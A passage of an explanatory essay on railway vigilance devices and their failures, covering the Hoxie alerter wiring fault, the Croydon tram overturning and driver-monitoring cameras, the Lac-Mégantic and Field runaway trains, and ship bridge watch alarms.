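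The table shows the horn being turned off less than a minute before the collision, which means that someone pressed a pedal after passing a yellow signal without responding to it. Yet NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* attributes the accident to a crew who had fallen asleep. Both could be true if the engineer was drifting in and out of sleep, or if he pressed the pedal by habit after the crossing. Someone could also have pressed it by accident. Investigators could not establish which of the two men was at the controls.

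Other signs suggest the crew were losing track of what was happening. As the train approached Hoxie, the conductor of a work train watched it pass to check for defects and radioed that it looked fine. He got no answer, though he would normally have expected one. The crew had been filling in a form to record the signals they passed, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* notes that the entries were detailed until shortly before the accident.

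But the same report rates fatigue as "not probable" for both men. The NTSB blamed the engineer's inadequately treated sleep apnea, the conductor's irregular schedule and the hour of the night. The NTSB's explanation is more convincing. The regulator's rating came from software that uses each person's recent shifts and sleep, with default settings when it has no information about sleep. Neither man could supply that information, and the default settings are unlikely to match the sleep of someone whose breathing keeps waking him. Of the four people involved, the software found fatigue probable only for the northbound engineer, who had handled his train properly.

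### Whether an alarm would have prevented it

Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016) reports that the alerter gave 10 seconds of light, then 10 seconds of light and increasingly loud sound, before the brakes came on. If the 53 seconds ran before the light, as on the Sugar Valley alerter, an engineer who did nothing would have triggered penalty braking 73 seconds after his last reset.

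Accounts differ on how many times the sequencer prevented this. In early 2015 the NTSB counted at least three, while the regulator's advisory mentions two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded and then braked the train. The throttle movement may explain the difference. The horn ran for 246 seconds, long enough for three complete 73-second cycles, but moving the throttle partway through would have restarted the timer and could have left time for only two.

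Even so, the throttle movement could not have prevented braking altogether if the alerter had been wired properly. Whenever it happened, the recorded data show no human action for at least 123 seconds either before or after it. In the worst case, the movement would have come just before the first penalty application was due, and the next would have come about 147 seconds before the collision. At a steady 45 mph, the train would then have had about 1.8 miles to go. It was moving more slowly in the earlier minutes, so the distance would have been shorter, though probably still more than a mile. Braking from there might not have stopped a train of over 7,000 tons, but it would have taken off much of its speed.

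All of this assumes that the engineer would have ignored the alerter's warnings. The Federal Railroad Administration wrote that it "cannot determine whether an alerter activation would have prevented the Hoxie collision". Without the leading locomotive's recorder, it could not rule out that he was also pressing the manual reset button. If he could work the horn pedal while failing to respond to a yellow signal, he could perhaps have reset the alerter in the same state, as the drowsy drivers in Marburg reset theirs. The horn had also sounded for four minutes without rousing him enough to brake, so another loud noise might not have done so either.

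The regulator's caution is justified, but the wiring was still a mistake. The alarm might have woken the engineer, and if he had slept through it, the brakes would have come on automatically. The sequencer prevented both by resetting the alerter. The NTSB listed it as a contributing factor, along with the lack of a working positive train control system, which can stop a train before it passes a red signal whether or not anyone in the cab is awake. In the board's view, that system would have prevented the accident.

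### The federal rule

In 2014, no federal rule required American freight locomotives of this age to have an alerter. The alerter rule, 49 CFR 229.140, at first covered only leading locomotives that entered service on or after June 10, 2013 and ran faster than 25 miles an hour. On January 1, 2017, it extended to older leading locomotives that ran above that speed.

It sets the interval between resets with a formula:

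interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

The Sugar Valley alerter had already used this calculation above 40 miles an hour. A train travelling at *v* miles an hour covers *v* ÷ 3,600 miles each second, so in 2,400 ÷ *v* seconds it covers 2,400 ÷ 3,600, or two thirds of a mile, whatever its speed.

| Speed | Interval | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 96 s | 0.67 miles |
| 45 mph | 53 s | 0.67 miles |
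| 60 mph | 40 s | 0.67 miles |

In practice the distances vary more than this, because the alerter's actual interval may differ from the formula by up to 10 seconds. At 60 miles an hour, a train could travel between half a mile and five sixths of a mile during one interval.

A fixed distance makes sense because the hazards ahead of a train, such as signals and other trains, are a certain number of feet away whatever its speed. But two thirds of a mile is long for Hoxie, where the yellow signal stood about 1.2 miles before the point of collision. If an engineer made his last control movement at that signal, at 45 miles an hour, the interval would use up two thirds of a mile and the 20 seconds of warnings another quarter of a mile, leaving roughly 1,500 feet for braking. A heavy freight train would still hit whatever was at the collision point, although more slowly.

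At 5 miles an hour, the formula allows eight minutes between prompts. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, asked for a maximum of about 120 seconds and for permission to set alerters to prompt more often than the formula at any speed. In *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), the Federal Railroad Administration accepted the request for a maximum at speeds below 20 miles an hour, where the interval must now be between 110 and 130 seconds. It refused to allow more frequent prompts at speeds of 20 and above. An American railroad therefore can't set its alerters to a cycle like the German one.

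The regulator cited a rear-end collision that killed two people at Red Oak, Iowa, in April 2011 as an example of how much a few seconds can matter. The striking train was going about 23 miles an hour, and its alerter would have activated about seven seconds after the collision. The regulator acknowledged that neither the formula, which gives 104 seconds at that speed, nor the industry's maximum would have saved them.

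### Activity that no person supplied

The rule lists the engineer's "horn activation handle" among the six controls that must reset an alerter. This requires a person to move the handle. The alerters on the old locomotives responded to the horn sounding instead, so an automatic horn sequencer could reset them without any movement by the engineer.

Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, described the fault as alerters "acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs". An alerter uses activity as a sign of attention, which fails when a machine supplies the activity. A horn sequencer can indefinitely produce the changes that a vigilance device requires, which a knotted handkerchief can't. Similarly, when an AI agent is waiting for a person's decision, an automatic reply can be mistaken for that person's response.

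The engineer at Hoxie used the pedal for its intended purpose and then left the horn on too long, a likely mistake for someone falling asleep. Nobody was trying to defeat the alerter. The fault is worse than an ordinary breakdown because drowsiness could both create the need for the alerter and keep it from working. An alert engineer would have turned off the horn, and the alerter would have returned to normal.

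Testing each device separately wouldn't have revealed the problem. According to FindLaw's text of the federal rule, crews must now test an alerter before a locomotive leads a train out, by letting the timer run down until the brakes come on. The Hoxie alerter would presumably have passed, since nobody sounds a horn during this test. The sequencer would have passed its own test by sounding two longs, a short and a long. To find the fault, someone had to run both at once and check that the alerter still timed out, just as someone had to test the pedal at Waterfall with a limp leg on it.

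In February 2015 the NTSB asked the regulator to notify railroads immediately, and to revise its regulations and inspection manual as needed to prohibit automatic systems from resetting an alerter. The regulator issued its advisory on December 1, almost ten months later. By then Union Pacific had modified its 40 locomotives with the fault, and the regulator knew of no others. It still advised every freight railroad to look for any system that could reset an alerter without direct action by the engineer, because many older and rebuilt locomotives remained in service.

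The Federal Railroad Administration (2016) did not change the rule. It told Congress that it had found no need to, and that it planned to train its inspectors to check for automatic resets and to add this check to their manual. It reasoned that the rule already required movement of the horn handle, so blasts from a sequencer did not comply. That reading fits the rule's purpose better than its wording. The text lists actions that must reset an alerter but does not prohibit others. A manufacturer could connect all six controls correctly, add a seventh reset from an automatic system, and argue that it had met every item on the list.

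The regulator later issued separate enforcement guidance on requiring a manual reset to restart the timer (Herrmann, *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01*). An explicit prohibition on automatic resets would have been simpler for builders to follow, and it will become more necessary as they automate other controls. For example, if software moves the throttle to hold a steady speed, an alerter connected to the engine's power setting would register those changes as the engineer's activity.

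## Sandilands, 2016: the move to watching the driver's eyes

A tramway in south London fitted cameras pointed at its drivers' faces after an accident in which a driver seems to have lost track of what he was doing for less than a minute. The cameras were meant to monitor attention more directly than the alerter at Hoxie could.

### The accident

At 6:07 a.m. on November 9, 2016, in darkness and heavy rain, a tram with 69 passengers came out of a tunnel in Croydon at 78 km/h. A sharp left-hand curve with a 20 km/h limit was less than 100 metres ahead, at Sandilands junction. The tram entered the curve at 73 km/h and rolled onto its side. Seven passengers died and 19 people suffered serious injuries. According to *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), the report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the tram would have overturned at any speed above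 about 49 km/h.

The driver had taken this curve at least 693 times in less than two years. He usually began braking at a gap between two tunnels, about 340 metres and 16 seconds before the speed sign. This time he passed the gap with the power still on. Eight seconds later he moved the controller to brake and back to drive within about a second. He braked again three seconds before the sign, too late for the ordinary brake to slow the tram enough. The hazard brake, which is for emergencies, might still have done so, but he didn't use it.

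RAIB thought the driver had most likely lost awareness of the driving task, possibly in a microsleep, which can last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. He had had almost nothing to do for the 49 seconds before his usual braking point, the longest such stretch on the network. He may also have been short of sleep. Someone manually downloaded a work document to his phone at 11 p.m., and the phone's alarm went off at 3:20 a.m. An inquest jury went slightly further and found that a microsleep was the probable cause, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Croydon tram incident Prevention of Future Deaths Reports* (2021).

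Within an hour of the accident, the driver told a police officer that he had thought he was heading the other way. RAIB warned that this might be his best attempt at an explanation rather than a true memory. If he was right, he was awake in the last few seconds but had lost his bearings in a tunnel that looked much the same in both directions at night.

### Why the dead man's control did not act

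The driver had to keep the controller pressed down with a force of 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, the weight of 600 to 900 grams. If he let go, an alarm would sound for four seconds and then the hazard brake would come on. The equipment worked when RAIB tested it, so he must have kept pressing. RAIB noted that the weight of an arm may be enough to hold the controller down, much as the weight of a leg was enough at Waterfall. The controller needed about a seventh as much force as the Waterfall pedal.

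A vigilance device with the British timing of about 65 seconds would not have helped. The driver had not moved the controls for 49 seconds when the tram reached the braking point, and it reached the speed sign 16 seconds later. Even if he had touched nothing in those 16 seconds, the brakes would have come on only at about the sign. The German cycle of 35 seconds could have stopped the tram in time, unless he responded to the warning out of habit. His brief movement of the controller would have reset an American alerter.

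RAIB recommended that British tramways look for systems "capable of reliably detecting driver attention state" and of responding automatically with an alarm, the brakes or both. If such systems proved effective, the tramways should set a timetable for fitting them. RAIB also recommended equipment that would automatically slow a tram approaching a dangerous curve too fast.

### The camera system

Croydon's trams already had cameras when RAIB published this recommendation in December 2017. That July, Transport for London (2017), which owns the tramway, had compared two products. One was a prototype that prompted the driver at regular intervals, as the specification required. The other, Guardian, from the Australian company Seeing Machines, gave a warning only when it detected a problem. Transport for London preferred Guardian because it monitored the driver constantly. Guardian also needed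 only a power supply from the tram, and tens of thousands of units were already in use, though none on rails.

Watching the driver's eyes avoided the Sifa's predictable prompts, which German drivers could answer while drowsy. But the device is not connected to the tram's controls, so it cannot stop the tram.

Forget (2017), in *Introduction of a fleet wide vigilance system*, described the equipment for London Trams, the part of Transport for London that maintains the fleet. Two infrared sensors sit on the dashboard, with one camera facing the driver and another facing forward. Software tracks small movements of the eyes, face and head for signs of fatigue or distraction. When it detects them, three things happen:

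1. An alarm sounds in the cab.
2. A unit under the driver's seat vibrates.
3. An alert goes to a data centre in Arizona and from there, almost immediately, to the tram operator, whose staff follow a written procedure.

The data centre also contacts the control room if a unit is faulty or someone has disabled it. This improves on the older devices, because nobody outside the cab could tell when Canadian crews put weights on their pedals.

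Guardian does not apply the brakes. CIHT's *London trams to monitor driver fatigue* reported an early announcement that promised a system that could also brake if it detected no driver activity for a time. In January 2018, on the manufacturer's advice, Transport for London ruled out connecting Guardian to the brakes. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2020), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, gave two reasons. Guardian had no safety integrity level, a formal rating of how dependably a safety system works, so the tramway could not have certified the combined system. Guardian also could not always distinguish an inattentive driver from one looking away from the track for a good reason, as drivers often must in city streets.

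Braking a tram can also injure passengers, because many of them stand. Hazard braking caused by driver error did more harm to passengers than anything else on the Croydon network. If every false alarm had set off the brakes, the device could have injured people even when the driver was alert.

The tramway instead uses a separate system that can brake a tram whatever the driver's condition. At 13 high-risk places, a beacon triggers full service braking if a tram passes more than 5 km/h or 10 percent above the speed limit, whichever is greater. Elsewhere, a driver who slept through the alarm and the vibration with his hand still on the controller would keep going until someone in the control room roused him.

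### Results at Croydon

London Trams planned a trial of only two weeks, on six trams, before switching Guardian on across the fleet. The useful figures come from later service. Stewart reported that Guardian recorded 382 fatigue events in the eleven months from April 2018 to February 2019. In the ten months from April 2019 to January 2020, after the operator had used the data to redesign drivers' duties, it recorded 167. Events per month therefore fell by about half. (The letter also gives a reduction of 44 percent, but 167 is 44 percent of 382, so somebody may have confused what was left with what had gone.)

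Later sources claim larger falls in fatigue events. Leach (2024), in *Exploring the effectiveness of driver attention and alertness monitoring devices for GB*, reported a 75 percent fall, and Seeing Machines' *Croydon Tramlink Advancing Safety, Wellbeing and Operational Excellence with Guardian* (2026) reports 86 percent. Neither gives the counts behind the percentage. All these figures seem to rely on the camera's own detections, so a software update that made Guardian less sensitive would look the same as drivers becoming less tired.

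Two other results depend less on the camera. Hazard braking caused by driver error fell by 52 percent, and drivers' own reports of incidents rose by 300 percent. The rise in reports is probably good news, because drivers had kept earlier incidents to themselves. Of the 59 drivers who answered RAIB's questionnaire, 21 had at some time missed their braking point in the Sandilands tunnels, and nine of them had needed the hazard brake. They hadn't told their managers, mainly because they feared the consequences. But the operator made many other changes after the accident, and there is no similar tramway without cameras for comparison.

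None of these results includes a false alarm rate, which is a serious gap. In the first period 130 drivers had a single fatigue event, and the tramway had only 146 drivers when RAIB surveyed them. Either nearly all the drivers dozed at some point or many of the events were errors, and the published totals don't show which. The operator also stated that no safety incident had followed a Guardian alert. This is weak evidence that Guardian is reliable, because a microsleep that the camera missed would have produced no alert.

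### Drivers' objections

The drivers' union Aslef complained that nobody had consulted its members. Aslef officer Finn Brennan also argued in BBC News' *Croydon crash* that there was no evidence the system would have prevented the accident. The union wanted equipment that would stop the tram, according to British Trams Online's *Tramlink drivers to strike*.

Aslef had a point. On dry rails, a driver who took a second or two to react and then used the hazard brake would have needed 77 to 105 metres to get below the overturning speed, so an alarm about five seconds before the sign could have been early enough. But the driver was apparently awake by then, since he had moved the controller three seconds earlier, and he may have believed he was somewhere else. A camera would have shown his eyes open. An alarm at the start of a microsleep, some seconds earlier, might have prevented the accident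 if his eyes had closed, though RAIB notes that eyes do not always close in a microsleep. The beacons protect that curve more reliably, and the union was right to ask for something like them.

Around 20 Aslef members also reported health problems, including blurred vision, headaches and dry eyes, according to SHP. Aslef and Unite, another union, called strikes for November and December 2017. Transport for London replied that independent testers had certified the device and that drivers received less than 2 percent of the infrared they would get from sunlight. Such a small dose makes lasting damage seem unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether the drivers had headaches. The unions eventually called off the action, according to LBC's *Train Safety Bosses Want To Put Spy Devices In Drivers' Cabs* (2018), which also records the device's nickname, "Spy in the Cab".

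Seeing Machines now admits that drivers' acceptance had to be rebuilt because of the rapid installation. The company reports that drivers have come to see Guardian as support for their wellbeing, but this claim comes from its own brochure, which is unlikely to include unhappy drivers. It also reports that Guardian's data led doctors to treatable conditions in a number of drivers, including sleep apnoea, diabetes and an overactive thyroid. The camera may have greatly benefited those drivers. But unlike a pedal, it can also let an employer learn of an illness from a driver's face before the driver knows about it.

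The argument has since moved to the main line, where the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, has organised a 12-month trial with three train companies. For the first month, it planned to have the device record drivers without issuing warnings, which should give the trial a baseline. Leach, who heads the board's human factors work, said the two most important conditions for success were treating staff fairly and involving them.

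RMT's *Train Driver In Cab Attention & Alertness Monitoring Device* (2025), a circular from another rail union, reports that the companies had to pause the trial because the equipment gave false readings, then restarted it more gradually. RMT opposes cameras in cabs altogether. It fears that the cameras will stay after the trial and that companies will lose interest in why drivers are tired. The operator in Croydon used the data to change drivers' duties, which is some evidence against the second fear. But an alarm costs less than a better roster, and nothing obliges other companies to do the same as the Croydon operator.

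### The American study of 2026

The American regulator published a more detailed test in July 2026. Dunn and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested whether equipment developed for cars could follow an engineer's eyes in a locomotive cab. They used a single fixed camera made by SmartEye and eye-tracking glasses called ETVision. All nine passenger engineers drove in front of the camera, and five also wore the glasses.

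The simulator run was deliberately dull, to make it hard to stay alert. Engineers drove two stretches of about two hours each on the line between Delaware and New Jersey, at night, at 80 miles an hour and with no stops. The run included eight temporary speed limits and eight obstructions to report, such as a shopping cart on the track. Several engineers said afterwards that they had struggled to stay alert.

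The camera tracked head position well for most of each session, but it tracked the pupils poorly more than half the time for every engineer. To detect a distracted engineer, the system needs to track where his eyes are pointing, because people looking at a phone often move their eyes without moving their heads.

Both systems also had long gaps. The camera tracked one engineer's head poorly for almost four and a half minutes, and the glasses lost track of another's pupils for nearly five minutes. The glasses once recorded an engineer's eyes as shut for more than three minutes, but the video showed that the glasses had slipped, so the software could no longer find his lower eyelid.

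The counts of dangerous moments are hard to trust for the same reason. The camera recorded engineers looking away from the track for more than five seconds 232 times, but 213 of those came from the five people wearing glasses. The researchers suspected that the infrared lights of the two systems had interfered with each other. For those five people, the glasses counted 65 eye closures longer than five seconds and the camera counted 32, even though the glasses' data were missing for half the session for three of them. Without brain recordings like those from Marburg, nobody can tell which count was more accurate.

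Engineers also stood up, leaned back and shifted in their seats, and they did this more as they grew tired, because moving helps people stay awake. The camera was therefore most likely to miss an engineer's face when he was tired and monitoring mattered most. Like the pedal at Thompsontown, a single fixed camera works properly only if a tired engineer stays in his seat.

Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was ready for real cabs. Several cameras would probably solve the problem of movement, but they would cost more. The engineers readily accepted the camera, which they could ignore, but found the glasses uncomfortable. Even so, the researchers expected objections to constant filming, because engineers might fear being punished for what a camera recorded. They mention radar as a less intrusive alternative, because it can detect breathing and heartbeat without taking a picture.

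These results don't contradict Croydon's, because the study tested a different product on nine people, and an American engineer has more room to move than a tram driver. But the results suggest that a railway can't assume a system will work in its cabs just because it works in cars or trams.

### Whether the exchange is worthwhile

A camera is harder to satisfy by reflex than a pedal, because a driver can't keep his eyes open for long out of habit once he has started to doze. A camera that tracks the eyes well can also detect a driver who answers every prompt while looking at his phone, but it can't show what he is thinking about. A driver who stares at the track while planning his holiday looks attentive, and so might one who has forgotten which direction he is travelling.

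A camera gives a less certain signal than a handle, which is either down or up. Its software estimates whether a face is drowsy, and will sometimes miss a drowsy driver or flag an alert one. False alarms are tolerable if they only shake the driver's seat and are rare enough that he doesn't learn to ignore them, but they are much harder to accept if they brake the tram and throw standing passengers to the floor. Croydon's arrangement therefore seems sensible, because the uncertain device only warns the driver and the brakes depend on a simple measurement of speed.

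When a camera loses sight of the driver, he may have stood up to stretch, left the cab or collapsed. Dunn and colleagues found that the SmartEye system could not distinguish these from a tracking failure, so designers have to decide when the device should sound an alarm. Sounding it every time will annoy drivers who stand up to stay awake, but with a delay, a collapsed driver may go unnoticed. The old dead man's control, which Croydon's trams still have alongside the camera device, handles a collapse well because a driver who falls out of the camera's view will usually let go of the handle.

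## Lac-Mégantic and Field: stopped trains that ran away

All the railway devices described so far that can brake a train are designed on the assumption that a stopped train is safe. Two Canadian accidents show that this assumption can be wrong. In each, a crew had stopped a heavy freight train on a slope, and it later began to roll by itself. Nobody was aboard the train at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, while three people were in the cab at Field, British Columbia. The Field train stopped in less than a minute and a half, but holding it on the slope required a force that lasted for the whole stop.

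### How the crew parked the Lac-Mégantic train

At about 10:50 p.m. on July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone stopped 72 tank cars of crude oil at Nantes and parked them on the main track for the night. The track sloped down at just under 1 percent towards Lac-Mégantic, seven miles away. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, he had three kinds of brake:

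- The automatic brakes act on every car and locomotive. They come on when pressure falls in the brake pipe that runs the length of the train, as on the New York subway in 1904.
- The independent brakes act only on the locomotives. Air from the locomotive's reservoir pushes the brake shoes against the wheels, so these brakes weaken if the air runs out.
- The hand brakes are mechanical and need no air. Someone turns a wheel on each vehicle to press the shoes against its wheels.

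The engineer stopped the train with the automatic brakes, applied the independent brakes and set seven hand brakes. He then released the automatic brakes to test whether the hand brakes would hold the train, but he should have released the independent brakes too. Because they were still on, the train stayed still, although the hand brakes were supplying only a third of the force needed to hold it.

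The company's chart called for at least nine hand brakes on a train of this length. The board's tests showed that nine would also have been too few, and that the train needed at least 15 and possibly as many as 26. The engineer and some of his colleagues had parked trains at Nantes with too few hand brakes before. Those trains had not rolled away because the crews always left a locomotive running, which kept the independent brakes supplied with air.

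### How the train lost its brakes

That night the running locomotive caught fire because of a poor engine repair. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, in line with the railway's instructions. The railway had sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives, and nobody started another engine. The traffic controller knew no locomotive was running but assumed the engineer had set enough hand brakes.

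The train then lost its brakes in four steps:

1. Just before midnight the engine stopped, and with it the compressor that supplied the air.
2. From about 12:06 a.m. the brake pipe lost roughly 1 pound per square inch (psi) a minute through ordinary leaks.
3. From about 12:14 the independent brakes lost pressure at the same rate.
4. At 12:58 their pressure had fallen from 69 psi to 27, and the train began to move.

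The board calculated the forces holding the train, in pounds:

| | Engine running | When the train moved |
|---|---|---|
| Hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Independent brakes | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | 146,700 | 146,700 |

A burst hose would have applied the automatic brakes, but this leak was too slow. The valves on the cars do not respond to small fluctuations, and apply the brakes only when pressure falls by about 3 psi a minute. In one test, investigators lowered the pressure in a car's brake pipe by 80 psi over 75 minutes, and its brakes never came on.

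The train reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 a.m. The disaster killed 47 people. The locomotives broke away and stopped on a rising slope in the eastern part of the town. Their hand brakes lost force as the wheels and brake shoes cooled, and an hour and a half later, during the evacuation, this caused some of the locomotives to roll back towards the centre and hit the others.

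### What the reset safety control did

The lead locomotive had a reset safety control, the Canadian vigilance device. It was set to activate only when the air pressure fell to about 30 psi, so leaving the cab empty did not trigger it.

The train's safety control could have helped when the firefighters switched off the breakers, because cutting power to such a device usually causes a penalty brake application. That would have applied the brakes on every car while the brake pipe was still full, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada thought the train would probably not have moved.

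The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Laboratory Report LP233/2013* explains why this didn't happen. The device, which had replaced the locomotive's original foot pedal, was connected directly to the battery, so it stayed powered when the breakers were switched off. A separate valve that brakes a speeding train would also have applied the brakes if it had lost power, but on this locomotive the battery powered that valve too.

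Connecting the safety device to the battery let it keep working if other circuits failed, but also meant that it did not apply the brakes when the locomotive lost power. Investigators found different wiring on two other locomotives from the train, and only one of them braked when they cut the power. They then opened the breakers on eight of the railway's locomotives, and five failed to brake. No rule required locomotives to brake when they lost power, so shop inspections did not have to check for it.

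The device was unlikely to help later, because it needed air to apply the brakes and most of the air had leaked away. By the time the train moved, the brake pipe was down to 32 psi, and the board considers anything below 40 psi too low to rely on for emergency braking.

### Locomotive CP 2275: the device in an empty cab

After Lac-Mégantic, Transport Canada, the federal regulator, required trains left unattended on main tracks to have a second physical safeguard besides hand brakes. It accepted a reset safety control with roll-away protection as the second safeguard, provided the air pressure was maintained. Roll-away protection starts the warning cycle if the train moves, if pressure in the locomotive's brakes falls below 25 psi, or if the device loses power. The rules now require these devices to be wired through the battery switch or a breaker, which addresses the fault at Lac-Mégantic.

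A minor collision at Estevan, Saskatchewan, in November 2016 showed the limits of the roll-away protection, which never activated when a parked train began to move. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R16W0242* (2018) concludes that the engineer went back to the cab for a paper towel and knocked the automatic brake handle to "release" without noticing. The brakes on his locomotive, CP 2275, should have held the train alone, but snow and ice had reduced their grip. The train crept forward at about 1 mile an hour. The engineer climbed back aboard and applied the emergency brakes, but seven seconds later the train hit a freight car on the main track, injuring nobody.

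Investigators later tested CP 2275 and two other locomotives of its series by moving each with a second locomotive. With the independent brakes fully on, the device did nothing until the locomotive reached 2 to 3 miles an hour. It then took about 25 seconds to start braking. The manufacturer's specification gave an activation speed of 0.5 miles an hour, but its software used 2.5. Canadian Pacific had discovered the difference six months before the collision but had not changed the setting.

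The board calculated how far a train like this one could roll down a very slight slope of 0.1 percent before penalty braking began, assuming a 30-second warning cycle:

| Activation speed | Distance before braking begins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mph | 62 feet |
| 1 mph | 213 feet |
| 2.5 mph | 1,200 feet |

The warning cycle makes sense when a driver may be awake and able to respond, but in an empty cab it only lets the train pick up speed for another half a minute. The train would then need more distance to stop.

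Transport Canada told railways to stop relying on the function until they had tested it. In their tests, it activated at 0.5 miles an hour or less on only 31 percent of the locomotives that used it as a second safeguard. Transport Canada still let railways resume using it if it worked as designed, because no rule specified a speed. Making it activate sooner would not solve the problem of lost air, either. On a test train built for the Lac-Mégantic investigation, the function activated when brake pipe pressure had fallen to 21 psi, but the brakes did not come on. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada therefore thinks that a backup for hand brakes should not depend on air.

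### Field, 2019

The engineer and conductor, rather than a vigilance device, stopped the train at Field because it was going too fast. On the night of February 3, 2019, they were taking 112 loaded grain cars, weighing about 15,000 tons, down a 2.2 percent slope at about −25 °C. The speed limit was 15 miles an hour. When the train reached 21, they applied the emergency brakes, as company rules required, and it stopped at 9:49 p.m. with about nine miles of steep descent ahead.

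How long the brakes hold after an emergency application depends on how well the cars' brake cylinders keep their air. Cold stiffens the cylinders' rubber seals, which makes them leak. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022) estimates that the train's brakes were producing about 61 percent of their theoretical maximum effort after the emergency application and less than 40 percent three hours later. By then average cylinder pressure had probably fallen below 31 psi, compared with the 77 psi that a full emergency application gives. Even a cylinder leaking at the industry's permitted maximum of 1 psi a minute would fall from 77 to 31 psi in 46 minutes.

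The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R19C0015* describes how the crew spent those three hours. They consulted a trainmaster by radio, a supervisor who had not trained on this hill. He decided they should set retaining valves on 84 cars but no hand brakes. Retaining valves keep some air in the brake cylinders when an engineer releases the brakes, so they would have helped control the train once it set off again, but they can't stop air from leaking through worn seals. Staff commonly understood the company's procedures to require nothing more after a first emergency stop.

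The conductor spent an hour setting the valves in the dark. The crew were near the end of their permitted hours, so a relief crew came out by road and then by snow-clearing vehicle, reaching the train at 12:20 a.m. They could not leave until the vehicle had cleared the track.

At 12:42 the train began to roll with its emergency brakes still on. The conductor and a trainee got off to set hand brakes, but the engineer called them back within seconds, as the train was picking up speed. He had no stronger brake to apply. The train reached 53 miles an hour and derailed on a sharp curve nine minutes after it started moving, killing all three.

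A vigilance device could not have helped them. They were awake, and all it could have done was apply brakes that were already on.

Canadian Pacific disputed the investigation's report the day it appeared, alleging "inaccuracies and misrepresentations" (Luczak, *CP Disputing TSB Accident Report*). But the engineer's radio call confirms the central fact that the train was moving with the emergency brakes applied.

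Canadian Pacific's 1990 instructions let an attended train stand on a slope with only its air brakes on. If the stop lasted more than two hours and the brakes needed recharging, the crew had to set enough hand brakes to hold the train while they recharged them. That instruction last appeared in 1993. The train at Field had been stopped for about two hours and 50 minutes when it rolled away. Crews had also reported for years that trains braked poorly on the hill in winter. In 2014, inspectors found brake cylinders on two grain trains that lost their air within 15 to 20 minutes. Canadian Pacific restricted trains in extreme cold for a time after that, but had no such restriction on this hill in 2019.

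### Hand brakes and automatic parking brakes

Air brakes can stop a train quickly and hold it for a while, giving the crew time to set the hand brakes that will keep it there. In 2020 Transport Canada introduced a rule requiring crews to set hand brakes after an emergency stop on a steep slope. A train like the one at Field would need 75 hand brakes set.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R22-02* calculates that even 75 hand brakes might not be enough. Its figures assume that workers turn the brake wheel about as hard as the people in its tests did. With fairly good friction between shoes and wheels, 41 hand brakes would hold the train while the cylinders still had 35 psi. It would take 75 at 10 psi and 120 with no air left, more than the number of cars on the train. Even the best friction the board considered would lower that last figure only to 116.

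Setting so many handbrakes is also slow. A worker has to climb onto each car, crank the wheel, get down and walk to the next. The board estimates that setting a large number would take several hours, and tired workers turn the wheel less hard. The crew can't safely test the handbrakes on a steep slope, because they would have to release the air brakes to do it.

An automatic parking brake avoids most of these difficulties. When the brake pipe empties, a mechanical latch locks the brake cylinder's piston in place, so the shoes stay against the wheels even if all the air leaks out. Refilling the pipe releases the latch. The manufacturer Wabtec designs its version to keep more than 80 percent of the braking force. At Field, 80 percent of the original 61 percent effort would have been about 49 percent, well above the level at which the train rolled. The latch by itself would probably not have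 prevented the Lac-Mégantic runaway, because it holds only brakes that are already on, and the engineer had released the brakes on the cars. Wabtec's version can also be set from the ground in place of a hand brake, but someone would still have had to set it on enough cars.

In 2022 the board recommended that Transport Canada require railways to fit these brakes to freight cars on a schedule, starting with trains that carry bulk goods through mountains. Progress has been slow. Early laboratory tests showed a large loss of braking force, which led a railway to halt a small field trial. The board and Wabtec blamed the test rig. In 2024 tests on an actual freight car, devices from two manufacturers kept their braking force after losing air pressure.

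In February 2026 the Railway Association of Canada, the industry's trade body, said it saw insufficient evidence that the brakes were needed. Its stronger objection is practical. Railways do not own most of the cars on Canadian tracks, and cars cross the American border. But full industry approval requires trials in service, and manufacturers can't run those without a willing railway. In March 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada rated Transport Canada's response "Satisfactory in Part" and kept the recommendation open. Transport Canada had given no timetable for deciding whether to use the brakes. An American research company expected results from its own tests by the end of 2026.

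### When the stop itself is dangerous

At Lac-Mégantic and Field, the crews were right to stop, and the danger came later, when the stopped trains ran away. In other cases, stopping can be the greater danger. If a train on fire stops in a tunnel, smoke collects around it and passengers have few ways out, so it may be safer to continue to open air. On some trains, the driver can therefore override a brake demand and choose a better place to stop.

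An override like this needs a driver who can use it. A vigilance device brakes because the driver has not responded, so he probably can't use the override, and the train stops wherever it is, which could be in a tunnel or on a mountain slope. Someone else then has to locate the train and secure it before its brakes run out of air.

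## Ship bridge watch alarms: passing silence to a second person

At Field, the danger came from holding a stopped train on a slope. Ships face a similar problem more often, because a ship without its engine drifts with the wind and current and can barely steer. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power in a storm off Norway. *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), by the Norwegian accident investigator NSIA, found that the ship came within a ship's length of running aground with more than 1,300 people aboard. In 2025, a fully laden ore carrier nearly grounded in a busy Australian channel after a switch was activated by mistake and shut down its engine, according to The Maritime Executive's *ATSB Finding of a Faulty Switch Causing Engine Shutdown Changes Operations*.

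If the officer on watch stops responding, the watch alarm on a ship's bridge sounds in other people's cabins. It is not connected to the engine or the rudder, so it does not change the ship's course or speed.

### The stages

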